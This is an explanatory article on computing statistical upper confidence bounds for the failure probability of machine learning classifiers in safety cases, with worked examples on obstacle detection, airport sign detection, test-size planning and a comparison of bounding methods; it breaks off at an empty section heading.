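# Statistical upper bounds on the failure probability of machine learning classifiers in safety arguments

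## Failure probability, confidence levels and safety arguments

Engineers use test results to calculate an upper confidence bound on a system's failure probability, which lets them claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the system fails no more often than the bound. Assessors have applied such statistics for decades to conventional safety software, including the protection systems of British nuclear power plants. Developers now need them for machine learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes.

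Suppose a vehicle uses a classifier to detect obstacles in camera images. Its developers test it on 1,000 images that each contain an obstacle, and it misses 3. An assessor asks what failure probability the developers may claim. The observed failure rate is 3 in 1,000, but the true failure probability could easily be higher if the test images were a lucky draw. At a confidence level of 95%, the most common method supports a claim of at most about 7.7 in 1,000, and only under certain assumptions about where the images came from.

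The developers want the number for a safety argument, a structured and reviewable case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers also call it a safety case or an assurance case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, which has a claim at the top, sub-claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Assumptions are also stated as claims that need support. Here the top claim would be that the vehicle is acceptably safe on certain roads. A claim further down is that the classifier misses an obstacle with at most a certain probability, and the test of 1,000 images is the evidence for that.

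### What counts as a failure

A demand is one occasion on which the classifier must give an answer. The word comes from protection systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which act only when something else has gone wrong. For such systems, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends stating the requirement as a probability of failure on demand. In the obstacle case, each image that contains an obstacle is one demand.

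The classifier computes a score for every image, say between 0 and 1, and reports an obstacle if the score passes a threshold. It can miss an obstacle (a false negative) or report one on a clear road (a false positive). False positives can also do harm, since a car that brakes unnecessarily may get hit from behind, but they need a separate claim with its own test.

The safety analysis determines which errors count. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a stop sign recogniser. It counts a safety violation only when the recogniser misses a sign and also gives the rest of the vehicle no warning that its answer may be wrong. The test set holds only images with stop signs, because no other image can produce a miss. Adding images that cannot produce a miss would lower the measured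 rate without improving the classifier. The developers of the obstacle classifier, for example, could have added 9,000 images of empty road to their test and divided the same 3 misses by 10,000, which would have made the rate ten times lower.

The failure probability is the chance that the classifier gives a wrong answer, of the kind that matters for safety, on a randomly drawn demand. "Randomly drawn" needs a distribution to draw from, and this is the operational profile: the probability distribution of the demands that the classifier will meet in use. Dong and colleagues put the two together in a definition which, for inputs that one can list, reads

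$$p = \sum_{x} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)$$

where $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.

A classifier therefore has a failure probability only for a particular use. Suppose that one misses obstacles in 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of night images. On a vehicle that meets 90% of its obstacles by day, its failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.003. On a delivery van that meets half its obstacles at night, the probability is about 0.0105, more than three times as high. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in general, noting that people who speak loosely of a product's reliability mean its reliability in a particular environment.

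### Why deterministic software can have a failure probability

Once trained, a typical classifier is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. Some engineers conclude that probability does not apply, since the classifier is either always right or always wrong about any given image. This view has influenced regulation. Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software, on the grounds that software fails systematically. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that guidance for aircraft software also avoids failure probabilities and calls for rigorous development instead.

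A deterministic classifier can still have a failure probability, because nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, and so nobody knows whether the next answer will be right. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on the statistics of software testing, makes this argument precise with an urn. The urn contains one ball for each run of a program, marked with that run's input. The ball is white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. The input fully determines the colour, which never changes. Yet a person who stirs the urn and draws a ball has a definite probability of getting a black one, equal to the share of black balls. If the person returns the ball and stirs again before each new draw, the draws behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the ordinary mathematics of coin tossing applies to the program.

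According to the chapter, the analogy also requires the program to start each run from the same state, because data left in memory from earlier runs could change the chance of failure. Every outcome must also be judged correctly. If the person who labelled the test images missed the same obstacle as the classifier, a failure would be counted as a success.

The draws must also be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each test case comes from the same distribution and does not depend on the others. Camera data easily violate this condition. Pai examines a system that detects "No Entry" signs at airports in a sequence of video images, and finds that the images are identically distributed but not independent, since each frame closely resembles the one before. An assessor therefore learns much less from a thousand consecutive frames of one parked lorry than from a thousand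 obstacles recorded on separate journeys.

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the outcome of the next toss, which no amount of study can make predictable, even for someone who knows that the coin lands heads half the time. The second is about how often the coin lands heads, and more tosses reduce it. The failure probability describes the first kind. An upper confidence bound deals with the second, which here is uncertainty about the value of the failure probability, and the bound falls towards the true value as the test grows.

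Regulators have accepted this reasoning for deterministic software. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. Kläs and colleagues think the case for using a probability is stronger for learned components, because some faults will very likely remain after development and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will cause failures.

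### Observed error rate, upper bound and score

Three numbers in the obstacle case are easy to mistake for one another.

The observed error rate on the test is 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.003. This is a reasonable estimate of the failure probability, but it may be too high or too low. If the true failure probability were 0.005, a test of 1,000 images would still produce three or fewer misses about a quarter of the time. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that such single figures give a false sense of safety. In its example, a classifier recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, a measured success rate of 98%. Adjusting only for the small number of signs, the institute lowers this figure to 96%, which roughly doubles the estimated miss rate.

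The upper confidence bound makes this kind of allowance by a fixed rule. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes as exact for binomial proportions, such as the proportion of failures in independent trials. For 3 failures in 1,000 trials, the bound at a 95% confidence level is about 0.0077. If the true failure probability were that high, only about one such test in twenty would produce three or fewer failures.

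The classifier's score applies to a single image. An image may get a score of 0.98 for "obstacle", and people commonly call this number the classifier's confidence. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of the field, also treats confidence as something a model has in a given prediction, which should be high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. Scores often don't follow this pattern. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a study of robots steered by camera, found that predictors were commonly overconfident about the class they chose before their scores were adjusted. In the obstacle test, the three missed images may well have had scores as extreme as those of the other 997. Calibration, which adjusts the scores against labelled data, can bring them closer to observed frequencies, but the result is still an estimate.

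"Confidence" has two meanings, and a safety argument that mixes them will mislead its readers. In machine learning, it usually means the score that the classifier produces for one image without knowing the right answer. In statistics, the confidence level is a property of the procedure an assessor uses to turn a count of failures into a bound. An average score of 0.99 therefore does not establish anything about the classifier "with 99% confidence" in the statistical sense. Pai, writing for aviation engineers, replaced the word with other terms because he found it so easy to misread.

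### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the true failure probability of the obstacle classifier is 0.005, and many teams each test it on 1,000 fresh images from the operational profile. Their failure counts will differ by chance, so their upper bounds will differ too.

| Misses in 1,000 images | 95% upper bound | Share of teams with this count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 3.3% |
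| 2 | 0.0063 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.0077 | 14.0% |
| 4 or more | 0.0091 or higher | 73.6% |

Only the teams with zero or one miss, 4% of the total, report a bound below the true value of 0.005. The other 96% report a bound above it. Whatever the true value, at least 95% of teams will report a bound at or above it, and usually somewhat more, because failures come in whole numbers. The 95% confidence level describes only this share. The American standard ASTM *E2334* (2023) likewise applies the word "confidence" to the long-run proportion of cases and not to any particular interval.

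The developers, however, have run one test and hold one bound, 0.0077. This does not justify saying that the failure probability lies below 0.0077 with a probability of 95%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this inference the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. It applies a probability that held before anyone saw the data to a bound that is now fixed, and either right or wrong. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the inference was allowed and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

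The difference can matter when an assessor has other evidence about the classifier, because the procedure does not use it. If an earlier test of the same classifier, on 10,000 images from the same operational profile, had produced 100 misses, the new bound of 0.0077 would very probably be too low, even though the team had applied a sound procedure correctly. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that to state a probability for this one classifier, an assessor must add a prior distribution, a description of which failure probabilities were plausible before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach, and expect the two approaches to agree to within an order of magnitude unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

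Specialists make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies, describes a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Critics have disputed the questionnaire's design, but later surveys found similar misunderstandings. Kläs and colleagues write that the failure probability lies below their bound "with probability CL", where CL is the confidence level. This wording does not affect their calculation, but it might mislead a reader of a safety argument.

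The 95% also depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. If the test images came from sunny days and the vehicle will drive in fog, the share of teams with a valid bound could be far lower than 95%, and the teams could not tell this from their failure counts.

### Black-box models and black-box methods

Assessors rely on testing because the alternatives are weak for learned classifiers, usually on the grounds that these classifiers are "black boxes". The term has two meanings. A model is a black box if nobody has fully specified its behaviour and nobody can work it out from the model's parameters. Developers may have all of a network's millions of weights and still be unable to say which images it will misclassify. The term also describes methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as counting failures on a test set, which works equally well on a ten-line program that anyone can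 read.

With conventional software, an assessor can try to compare the code with a specification. For the obstacle classifier, this would require a formal rule for which arrays of pixels show an obstacle, and developers use machine learning because they lack such a rule. Pai makes the same point mathematically, stating that the true function from inputs to correct answers is usually unknown and that one cannot calculate the error on unseen inputs exactly. One can prove more limited properties, such as that small changes to an image leave the answer unchanged, but Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image passes this check perfectly. They use such evidence only together with the correct labels and the operational profile.

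A good development process gives only modest confidence that a product will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion about a method, and then sees it succeed in all of *n* projects, should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

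Statistical testing remains a main source of evidence because it needs neither a formal specification nor access to the model's internals. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, also recommends it for software but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. By the standard's figures, claiming a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 demands without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in that probability requires ten times as many demands.

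## Setting the error rate a classifier must meet

An upper bound on a classifier's failure probability is useful only if someone has decided how high that probability may be. Safety engineers start with a tolerable hazard rate for the whole system, such as one collision per million hours of driving, and derive from it how often the classifier may fail.

### The hazard budget

Suppose that the vehicle with the obstacle classifier may hit an obstacle at most once in a million hours. Faulty brakes or steering can also cause such a collision, so the engineers reserve only half of this budget for obstacles that the classifier misses. The vehicle meets an obstacle in its path once every ten hours on average. It also carries a radar, which stops the vehicle in 99 of every 100 cases in which the classifier has missed the obstacle. If the classifier decides from one image per obstacle, its permitted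 failure probability is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{H\,s}{d\,c} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

where $H$ is the tolerable hazard rate per hour, $s$ the classifier's share of it, $d$ the number of demands per hour, and $c$ the chance that a miss leads to a collision. The classifier may therefore miss at most 5 obstacles in 10,000. The test with 3 misses in 1,000 images supported a claim of only 77 in 10,000, which is about fifteen times too high.

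The result depends on the accuracy of all four inputs, and $c$ is easy to get wrong. The radar's 99% success rate must hold for the obstacles that the camera misses, which may be unusually hard for the radar too. If the radar stops the vehicle in only 90% of those cases, the limit for the classifier becomes ten times stricter.

The hazard rate $H$ is partly a social choice. Kläs and colleagues mention two principles for setting it. Under "minimum endogenous mortality", a new technology may raise the lowest death rate from natural causes by only a small fraction. Under "positive risk balance", it must do less harm than whatever it replaces, such as human drivers.

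A requirement also needs a confidence level. In their stop sign example, Kläs and colleagues combine a limit of 0.002 with a confidence level of 99.99%. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the developers must then find fewer than 149 misses, compared with the 200 expected at a failure rate of 0.002. Some of the limit may also have to cover situations that the test does not represent, such as a car built for German roads crossing into France. Kläs and colleagues assume that the recogniser always fails in such situations. If they make up 0.0005 of all demands, the upper bound from the test must stay below about 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

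### The IEC 61508 bands

IEC 61508 provides a common scale that sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure probabilities.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
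| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The probabilities of failure on demand apply to functions that must act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly rates apply to functions that act more often or all the time, such as collision avoidance. The limit of 1 in 1,000 for the Sizewell B protection system is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Developers of classifiers can easily use the wrong column, where the stop sign recogniser's limit of 0.002 per sign looks like SIL 2. At this limit, a car that passes ten stop signs an hour would miss one without warning every 50 hours. That is far too high for even the SIL 1 band for hourly rates, so other parts of the car would have to catch nearly all of these misses. The bands also apply to a complete safety function, of which the classifier is only one part.

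Experts can disagree widely about which safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that one detailed risk analysis of automated driving functions on railways resulted in levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. Comparing the system with a human driver also leaves the target uncertain. Assuming that a driver makes one error per thousand hours makes the target comparatively strict. Yet Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could prevent only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they had little chance to see an obstacle and react in time.

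### A worked example: signs at an airport

Pai gives a full derivation for the "No Entry" sign detector in an aircraft emergency braking system, which alerts the crew when they taxi towards a restricted area.

Pai takes the hazard budget from an earlier safety assessment of the system. That assessment rates a missing alert as a "minor" failure, for which aviation guidance permits a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The pilots remain the main safeguard, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Over a four-hour flight, the limit is 4 in 1,000. The assessment allots a tenth of this, 4 in 10,000 per flight, to the learned component's failures to detect signs. An aircraft encounters an average of two signs per flight that the component should detect, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. He states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per sign.

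The component uses several images to decide whether a sign is present. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, travels 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot takes to react, then needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the camera can detect the sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The classifier processes 12 images in this time, and the component confirms a sign if the classifier detects it in at least 6 of them.

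The component therefore misses a sign when the classifier misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If each image has the same miss probability $p$, and the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of missing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Here $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images are misses. With $p = 0.124$, the terms are:

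| Images missed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0001842 |
| 8 | 0.0000163 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000011 |
| Total | 0.0002015 |

The total is 2 in 10,000, plus a small excess from rounding, so the classifier may miss a sign in at most about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which brings the sum down to 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. The difference between 10% and 12.4% leaves room for error in the test, and Pai uses it to calculate how many test images the developers need.

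Anyone reusing the method needs the exponent $12-i$, as above. Two of Pai's formulas have $n-1$ instead, where $n$ is the number of images. This is probably a misprint, because Pai's limit of 0.124 agrees with the correct form. With $n-1$, a miss probability of 0.124 appears to give only 0.9 missed signs in 10,000.

A classifier that misses one image in ten can satisfy a limit of 2 in 10,000 here only because the component combines 12 images and the calculation treats them as independent. Successive video frames are not independent. In the worst case, the classifier would miss the same signs, such as faded ones, in all 12 images, and the component would miss one sign in ten. Pai uses the binomial model only to set the requirement, so the developers must check the finished component on realistic sequences. They should test both the per-sign and per-image limits.

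### Separate targets for misses and false alarms

Pai's requirements cover only situations in which a sign is present. He treats a missing alert and an unnecessary alert as separate failures, and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they include false positives. Thomas and Conrad likewise list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal for trains, alongside recognizing people and dangerous objects.

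The two kinds of error need separate targets because they arise on different demands, and one kind of demand can be far more frequent than the other. Suppose the obstacle classifier processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and nearly all of them show a clear road. If it reports an obstacle in 1 of 10,000 clear images, the vehicle will brake needlessly three or four times an hour, which is intolerable. If it meets an obstacle every ten hours and misses 1 in 10,000, it will miss one every 100,000 hours, which may be excellent.

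Developers can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. In the airport system, they can do this by changing the number of detections the component needs to confirm a sign. The table below applies the binomial formula to three settings. The last column uses an illustrative rate of 5% for wrongly detecting a sign in an image without one.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss probability per image | Chance of a false alarm in 12 images |
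|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.173 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

Requiring five detections instead of six allows the classifier to miss more images, but makes false alarms about 17 times as common. A developer with a target only for misses would therefore have an incentive to lower the number of detections required. The earlier assessment of the airport system required five and permitted a miss probability of 0.19 per image. By the binomial formula, these values would lead to about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice Pai's limit.

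### Averages and dangerous subgroups

If the target for misses is an average over all obstacles, a classifier can meet it and still often miss one kind of obstacle. Suppose that 1 in 500 obstacles is a cyclist at night, and that the classifier misses 20% of these but only 0.5 in 10,000 of the others. Its overall probability of missing an obstacle is 0.002 × 0.2 + 0.998 × 0.00005, or about 4.5 in 10,000, which is within the limit of 5 in 10,000.

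The average would correctly predict the total harm if all misses were equally harmful, but a collision with a cyclist is more likely to kill someone than one with a fallen branch, and the radar may also be worse at detecting cyclists. The average also doesn't reflect who bears the risk, here mostly people who cycle at night. The engineers can give each important group its own share of the hazard budget and calculate a separate limit from that group's frequency and the consequences of missing it.

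ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) takes a similar approach to robustness, a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. It requires developers to evaluate each part of the intended domain against its own threshold. For trains, Thomas and Conrad describe a proposal to divide the operating conditions into many narrowly defined sets and check the classifier on each. Such divisions require more testing, since each set needs enough test cases of its own.

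Rare groups need particular attention because machine learning models tend to perform poorly on them. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that continued training on common cases can lead a model to overlook extreme but critical conditions. The average error rate could then fall while the most dangerous errors became more frequent.

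### Standards and guidance in late 2026

Thomas and Conrad found no universally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. Several organisations are now writing such rules, but the rules that cover thresholds generally leave developers to choose and justify the figures.

TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. The first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The second part will give guidance and the third will give examples. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for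 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. Thomas and Conrad explain that it covers unsafe behaviour caused by AI components' insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It supplements the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

The draft on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers thresholds in the most detail. It requires developers to set them before the assessment and justify them from the task, the domain and established good practice. For one group of methods, developers must set a "critical probability" and then show that the network violates the robustness property less often than this. For tests with specified disturbances, however, the draft counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A system could pass such a test by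 chance, so a safety argument should compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Voting on the draft had closed by 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC's entry still lists the standard as under development.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates European aviation, calls on applicants in its March 2024 guidance to define metrics, target values and thresholds for checking that their design assumptions continue to hold in service. Pai objects that this guidance does not explain how to derive a valid requirement for the learned component from a system's safety objective. His method is meant to fill this gap. EASA (2026) has since released a new version, open for comment until 12 August, that extends the guidance to advanced automation.

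EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI systems that assist or cooperate with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It wants a clear link between the evidence for an AI system and the aviation safety assessment.

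### Whether software should have a numerical target

Engineers disagreed about numerical targets for software long before they used machine learning. In civil aviation, hardware must not exceed a maximum failure probability. Software instead receives a "development assurance level", which determines how rigorously its developers must work. The level is higher when a failure would have more severe consequences.

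Those who favour this approach point out that software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, and that a developer who knows of a mistake should correct it instead of allowing for it. A numerical target may also encourage developers to stop improving the product once they reach it. For the most critical systems, testing cannot show whether the target has been met. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could confirm the rate of one failure in a billion hours required of critical aircraft systems.

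Kläs and colleagues reply that safety standards already set a numerical target for the complete safety function. Undiscovered software faults contribute to the function's real failure rate even if the calculation omits them, and omitting them amounts to assuming that the software never fails. That assumption may be defensible for a short program that several people have checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for an image classifier.

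Machine learning also weakens the alternative to a numerical target, which is to rely on evidence of careful development. Thomas and Conrad describe three problems with this evidence. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to particular requirements. Reviewers cannot check the weights for correctness by reading them. Standards also call for measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, but a neural network's code is so simply structured that a single random input can run most of it. Without this evidence, a rigorous process is a much weaker basis for judging how often the classifier will fail.

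The two approaches can be combined. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical limit for learned components. Kläs and colleagues want a safety argument to show that the developers have met the numerical target and have reduced faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Their example is a safety warning for a risk so low that people previously accepted it without one. Even a warning that often fails to appear would be better than none, so its numerical target could be very lenient, but the second requirement would still oblige the developers to fix the faults they reasonably can.

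The case for setting a numerical limit on the error rate is strongest when a test of realistic size can confirm that the classifier meets it, which depends largely on the system's design. Thomas and Conrad expect individual learned components to reach only the lower integrity levels. More demanding applications therefore need additional safeguards, such as a conventional program that checks the classifier's answers. In the obstacle example, the radar is the additional safeguard. With it, the classifier is allowed to miss up to 5 obstacles in 10,000, which the developers could confirm at 95% confidence with about 6,000 test cases and no misses. Without the radar, the limit would be 5 in a million, and they would need about 600,000 test cases, again with no misses.

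## Calculating an upper bound from test failures

The developers of the obstacle classifier counted 3 misses in 1,000 images. To calculate an upper bound from this count, they rule out the failure probabilities that would make so few misses implausible. The bound is the largest failure probability that remains.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose that the images are independent draws from the operational profile and that the classifier misses each with probability $p$. The chance of at most $k$ misses in $n$ images is then

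$$F(k; n, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

This chance falls as $p$ rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to produce a low count. For 3 misses in 1,000 images it takes these values:

| Supposed failure probability | Chance of 3 or fewer misses |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 43.3% |
| 0.005 | 26.4% |
| 0.006 | 15.0% |
| 0.007 | 8.1% |
| 0.00774 | 5.0% |
| 0.008 | 4.2% |

At a confidence level of 95%, the developers rule out every failure probability for which the chance of seeing so few failures is below 5%. The largest remaining value, about 0.00774, is the upper bound. For a general confidence level $1-\alpha$, the bound $U$ solves $F(k; n, U) = \alpha$, or is 1 if every test failed. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the bound as the largest error rate consistent with the observed count.

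Nobody needs to solve this equation by trial and error, since the solution is a quantile of the Beta distribution:

$$U = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

Here $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the value that a Beta-distributed quantity with parameters $a$ and $b$ is below with probability $q$. For the obstacle test, $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(0.95; 4, 997)$ is 0.00774. The formula is BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 997) in Excel and qbeta(0.95, 4, 997) in the statistics language R.

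The Beta distribution appears because one can simulate the test by drawing 1,000 numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and counting a miss whenever a number is below $p$. There are at most 3 misses exactly when the fourth-smallest number is at least $p$, and the fourth-smallest number follows a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 997. *RubricWorld* (2026) points out that the quantile is only a way to compute the bound, though readers who know Bayesian statistics may take the formula for a statement of prior belief.

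At every sample size, the chance that the upper bound falls below the true failure probability $p$ is at most $\alpha$. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the matching guarantee for the lower bound, and the same argument works for the upper one. The upper bound is too low only when the count $k$ is so small that $F(k; n, p)$ is less than $\alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the highest such count. The chance that the bound is too low is then the chance of getting $k^*$ or fewer misses, which is $F(k^*; n, p)$ and therefore less than $\alpha$. At a true value of 0.005, for example, $k^*$ is 1, which is why only 4% of the teams that each tested 1,000 images reported a bound that was too low.

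Many statistics programs return a two-sided interval by default. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of interval for the probability that a model produces harmful text. A two-sided 95% interval splits the permitted 5% chance of error between its two ends, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound, which is 0.0087 for the obstacle test. Quoting 0.0087 as a 95% bound is safe but needlessly pessimistic.

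### Tests without a failure

If the classifier misses nothing, the sum has a single term, $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. This is called the "rule of three" because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. A thousand images without a failure would therefore support a claim that the failure probability is at most about 0.003. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

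Read in the other direction, the formula shows how many failure-free tests a limit requires. The number is $\ln \alpha / \ln(1-p)$, rounded up.

| Limit on failure probability | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Extra confidence is cheap compared with a stricter limit. Going from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many tests again.

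A plan that permits no failures is the shortest, but a good classifier can easily fail it. One whose true failure probability is 0.0005, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. The developers can plan for a longer test that permits a few. *Available Guardrails* gives a convenient rule for this: the upper bound is at or below a limit $L$ exactly when $F(k; n, L) \le \alpha$. One can therefore find the number of tests for each permitted count, then put a guess at the true failure probability into the same formula $F$ to see how likely the classifier is to pass. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the plans are:

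| Failures permitted | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true value is 0.0005 | Chance of passing if the true value is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |

The developers must choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 4,742 cases to try to pass on the second row. A classifier with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, which exceeds the 5% limit. Each further extension would raise that percentage.

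### Hoeffding's inequality and the normal approximation

Papers on machine learning often use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It applies to the average of any independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, and gives the upper bound

$$U_H = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Textbooks also teach the normal approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. At 95% confidence its bound is $\hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p = k/n$ is the observed failure rate. For 1,000 tests, the three methods give:

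| Failures in 1,000 | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0387 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.0077 | 0.0417 |
| 100 | 0.1156 | 0.1170 | 0.1387 |

Hoeffding's bound is valid but very loose for rare failures. The inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including a fair coin, whose variance of 0.25 is far larger than the variance of about 0.003 for a classifier that fails three times in a thousand. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million failure-free tests, 500 times as many as the exact method. Hoeffding's bound is useful when each test yields a graded loss, such as the share of an obstacle that the classifier's outline leaves out, because the binomial distribution then doesn't apply. *COIN* (2025), a paper on controlling the error rate of models that answer questions,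 contains proofs of both bounds.

The normal approximation can give a bound that is too low. After a test without failures, its bound is zero, which would mean that the classifier never fails. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, require a valid method to reach its stated confidence level at every true failure probability. The actual level at a given true probability is the total probability of all failure counts for which the bound is high enough. With 1,000 tests and a true probability of 0.005, the normal bound is too low for counts of 0, 1 and 2, which together occur 12.4% of the time, so the actual level is about 88% instead of the stated 95%. At a true probability of 0.001 it is only 63%, because more than a third of such tests produce no failures. The Clopper-Pearson bound meets the requirement at every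 true probability and a computer can calculate it instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation in a safety argument.

Coppola and Mazo wrote their paper to correct another substitution, the use of conformal prediction by several research groups to try to certify the safety of learned controllers. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. When the only possible outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", a predictor can meet this guarantee by including both often enough. A set with both outcomes always includes the right one, but it doesn't show how probable the unsafe outcome is. Coppola and Mazo conclude that binomial intervals suit this problem better.

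### Recalculating the airport example

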